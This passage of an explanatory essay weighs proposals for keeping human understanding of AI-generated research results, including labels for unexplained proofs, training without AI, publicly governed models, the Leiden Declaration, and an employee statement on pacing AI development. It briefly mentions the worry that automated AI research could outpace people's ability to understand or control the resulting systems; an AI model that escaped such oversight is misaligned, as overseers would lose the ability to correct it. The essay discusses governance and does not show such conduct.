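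Since outsiders can't see whether a person or an AI system really chose a hypothesis, Heidari and Mohseni want a named person to take responsibility for each research question, give reasons for it and have the authority to reject an AI system's suggestion. Others can then question that person in talks, job interviews and peer review. According to the paper's own disclosure statement, Claude suggested wording for the paper's test, and Heidari adopted it with minor changes. By the paper's standard, this is acceptable as long as the two authors can defend the test themselves.

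The test works less well for a whole field than for one project. Suppose 100 laboratories each consider handing the same technique to AI. Each can reasonably say that the community will keep the skill, because 99 other laboratories have it. If they all reason this way, the skill disappears. Heidari and Mohseni want applicants for funding to submit a plan saying where they will use AI and how they will keep their understanding. A funder that read all the plans might notice that nobody intended to do the technique by hand.

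A bigger weakness is that the companies producing many of the results aren't bound by scientists' norms in the same way. Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge this and call their recommendations helpful but not sufficient. They suggest that people can still use the principle to judge companies. Publishing results openly with machine-checkable proofs and funding efforts to understand them would count in a company's favour, while publishing faster than people can examine the results would count against it. OpenAI's October release was mixed by this standard, since it was open and many of the papers had Lean proofs, but it came far too fast for mathematicians to absorb.

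### Labelling what nobody understands

Heidari and Mohseni propose labels for results that arrive before anyone understands them. A paper reporting a result found by AI would state whether any person can explain why it holds, and later papers that relied on the result would state this too. Funders would pay for work to explain verified findings that no one yet understands. They would start with findings whose failure would be damaging or hard to reverse, those that many other findings depend on, and those that affect what people decide to pursue.

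Under these rules, a mathematician who used the Riemann hypothesis today would note that nobody can yet fully explain its proof. The proof would also be near the front of the queue for explanation because so many other results depend on it, even though it has no immediate practical applications.

The labels are fairly easy to enforce, because colleagues can test an author's claim to understand a result by asking questions. But labels don't make anyone understand more, so they help with premise 3 only if people do the explaining. That would take a change in what earns respect. Manderscheid writes in CNA that over the past century mathematicians have come to give more prestige to solving problems than to understanding the solutions.

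Labels could also become too common to be useful. Suppose nobody understands 5 per cent of the results in a field, and a typical paper relies on 20 results picked at random. About 64 per cent of papers would then rely on at least one of these, and readers might start to ignore the warning. Labels can go out of date too, if the only people who could explain a result retire.

Some existing rules come close to this proposal. According to *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, many journals ask authors to declare how they used AI, although the declarations are voluntary in practice and impossible to police. The preprint server arXiv has decided to penalise authors whose papers contain unchecked AI errors, such as references to nonexistent papers. An author could follow both rules and still publish a correct theorem that nobody can explain, because the rules cover only how people used AI and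 whether they checked its work.

### Exceptions for urgent need

Heidari and Mohseni would let researchers set aside the requirement of understanding when speed matters enough. During a deadly epidemic, for example, researchers could leave an entire investigation to AI, though people would still choose the goals. The exception would apply only if the stakes are exceptional, the people affected or their representatives decide democratically, researchers disclose the exception, and the results get priority for later explanation.

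This exception is their most direct answer to the objection that requiring understanding leads to deaths, and it deliberately suspends their protection against premise 3. The exception would be hard to keep narrow. Cancer kills millions of people every year, so its patients could argue that the stakes are always exceptional. In a fast epidemic, a parliament might need weeks to debate an exception that researchers need within days, so governments could vote in advance on the kinds of emergency that qualify. The promise of later explanation is also easy to break, since money and attention tend to move on once an emergency is over.

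### Training and examining people without AI

To counter premise 4, Heidari and Mohseni want new researchers to do the skill-building parts of their work without AI until senior colleagues judge them competent. Universities would test that competence directly. A doctoral student might analyse data in front of the examiners, defend her methods aloud and criticise a paper she had never seen. This is more practical than trying to catch students who use AI at home. The experiments on skill loss give some support to practising first and getting help later.

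Universities would need to reward the people who teach. Heidari and Mohseni suggest judging supervisors by what their former students go on to do, because AI makes it easy to inflate the number of papers supervisors write with their students. Marchal and colleagues make a related proposal for "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect human resilience.

A training rule doesn't create jobs, however. If laboratories have no paid work for beginners, good examinations will certify only the few who come anyway. Students who spend years working without AI will also publish less than rivals who use it from the start, so a university may lose applicants if it is the only one to adopt the rule. The system also needs examiners who can do the work themselves, so it would be much easier to start now than in 30 years.

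### Models that the public controls

Heidari and Mohseni favour open or publicly governed models for scientific use, to limit the influence of a few AI companies over which questions scientists pursue. A public body could, for example, keep a model useful for research on tropical diseases even if no company expected to profit from doing so. Such models address the part of premise 5 in which control passes to companies, and they give researchers an alternative if a company withdraws its system or raises the price.

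A public model could be just as hard to understand as a private one, so it would do little to address premise 3. It might also be less capable. If the private model solved nine out of ten of a chemist's problems and the public one solved six, she would probably use the private one whenever she had a deadline. Governments would have to keep spending enough for the public model to stay nearly as capable as private ones, or persuade researchers to accept slower results for the sake of independence.

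### The Leiden Declaration

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) asks mathematicians to consider whether protecting the values of their field is worth a delay in getting results. A working group of 16 wrote it after about 60 people met in Leiden, in the Netherlands, in September 2025 to discuss the mechanisation of mathematics. It was published on 2 June 2026.

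They also want mathematicians to disclose the tools they use and take full responsibility for the correctness of their papers. Professional bodies might require a human description of the central argument in any result obtained with automated tools. The group wants public laboratories financially independent of industry, and warns that researchers may otherwise start choosing questions because they suit automation. The recommendations therefore mostly address premises 3 and 5.

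The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. The Edinburgh Mathematical Society called it timely and important in a 2026 notice. The declaration sets out principles, and each organisation still has to write its own rules. It also acknowledges that mathematicians have no recognised role in companies' decisions comparable to their role in universities and public policy.

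Events since June show how much that matters. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* describes an open letter in which 25 leading mathematicians complained that AI companies often rush to announce solutions without leaving time for a proper write-up. On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, because the committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. Announcing the result before anyone outside could examine it went against the spirit of the declaration, although checking the proof before release was in keeping with it.

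Even a published description may not be enough. Hindustan Times also reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge compared OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes problem with the accompanying Lean code and found that they didn't match. Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But a mathematician who studied the paper would not have been studying the proof that Lean had checked.

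### Slowing the development of AI

Scientists' rules can't control how fast companies improve their AI systems. In a July 2026 statement called "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). They worry that AI research could accelerate until people can no longer understand or control the systems it produces.

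The statement is the only one of these proposals that directly addresses premise 2. Slower progress would also give people more time to absorb results and train successors. In the earlier example, people in a field can absorb 100 new results a year. If the number of new results grew by 10 per cent a year instead of 50, then after five years they could absorb 62 per cent of the new results instead of 13 per cent.

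But the signatories ask for the ability to slow down, and their text doesn't call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes. Fortune (2026) describes its language as careful and slightly vague. The signatories say that the necessary technical and political tools don't exist. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), companies haven't slowed down on their own because competition makes it too risky for any of them to do so alone.

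Governments have some power over AI companies. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But delaying a release doesn't necessarily slow a company's internal research, and that research could widen AI's lead.

Slowing AI development also wouldn't stop existing systems from producing results. The model behind OpenAI's October manuscripts could go on writing papers even if nobody built a better one. Companies could release such results more gradually to give people time to study each batch. But they would then be withholding finished proofs, which is what mathematicians objected to in the Yang–Mills case. If they withheld a drug design in the same way, patients would suffer from the delay.
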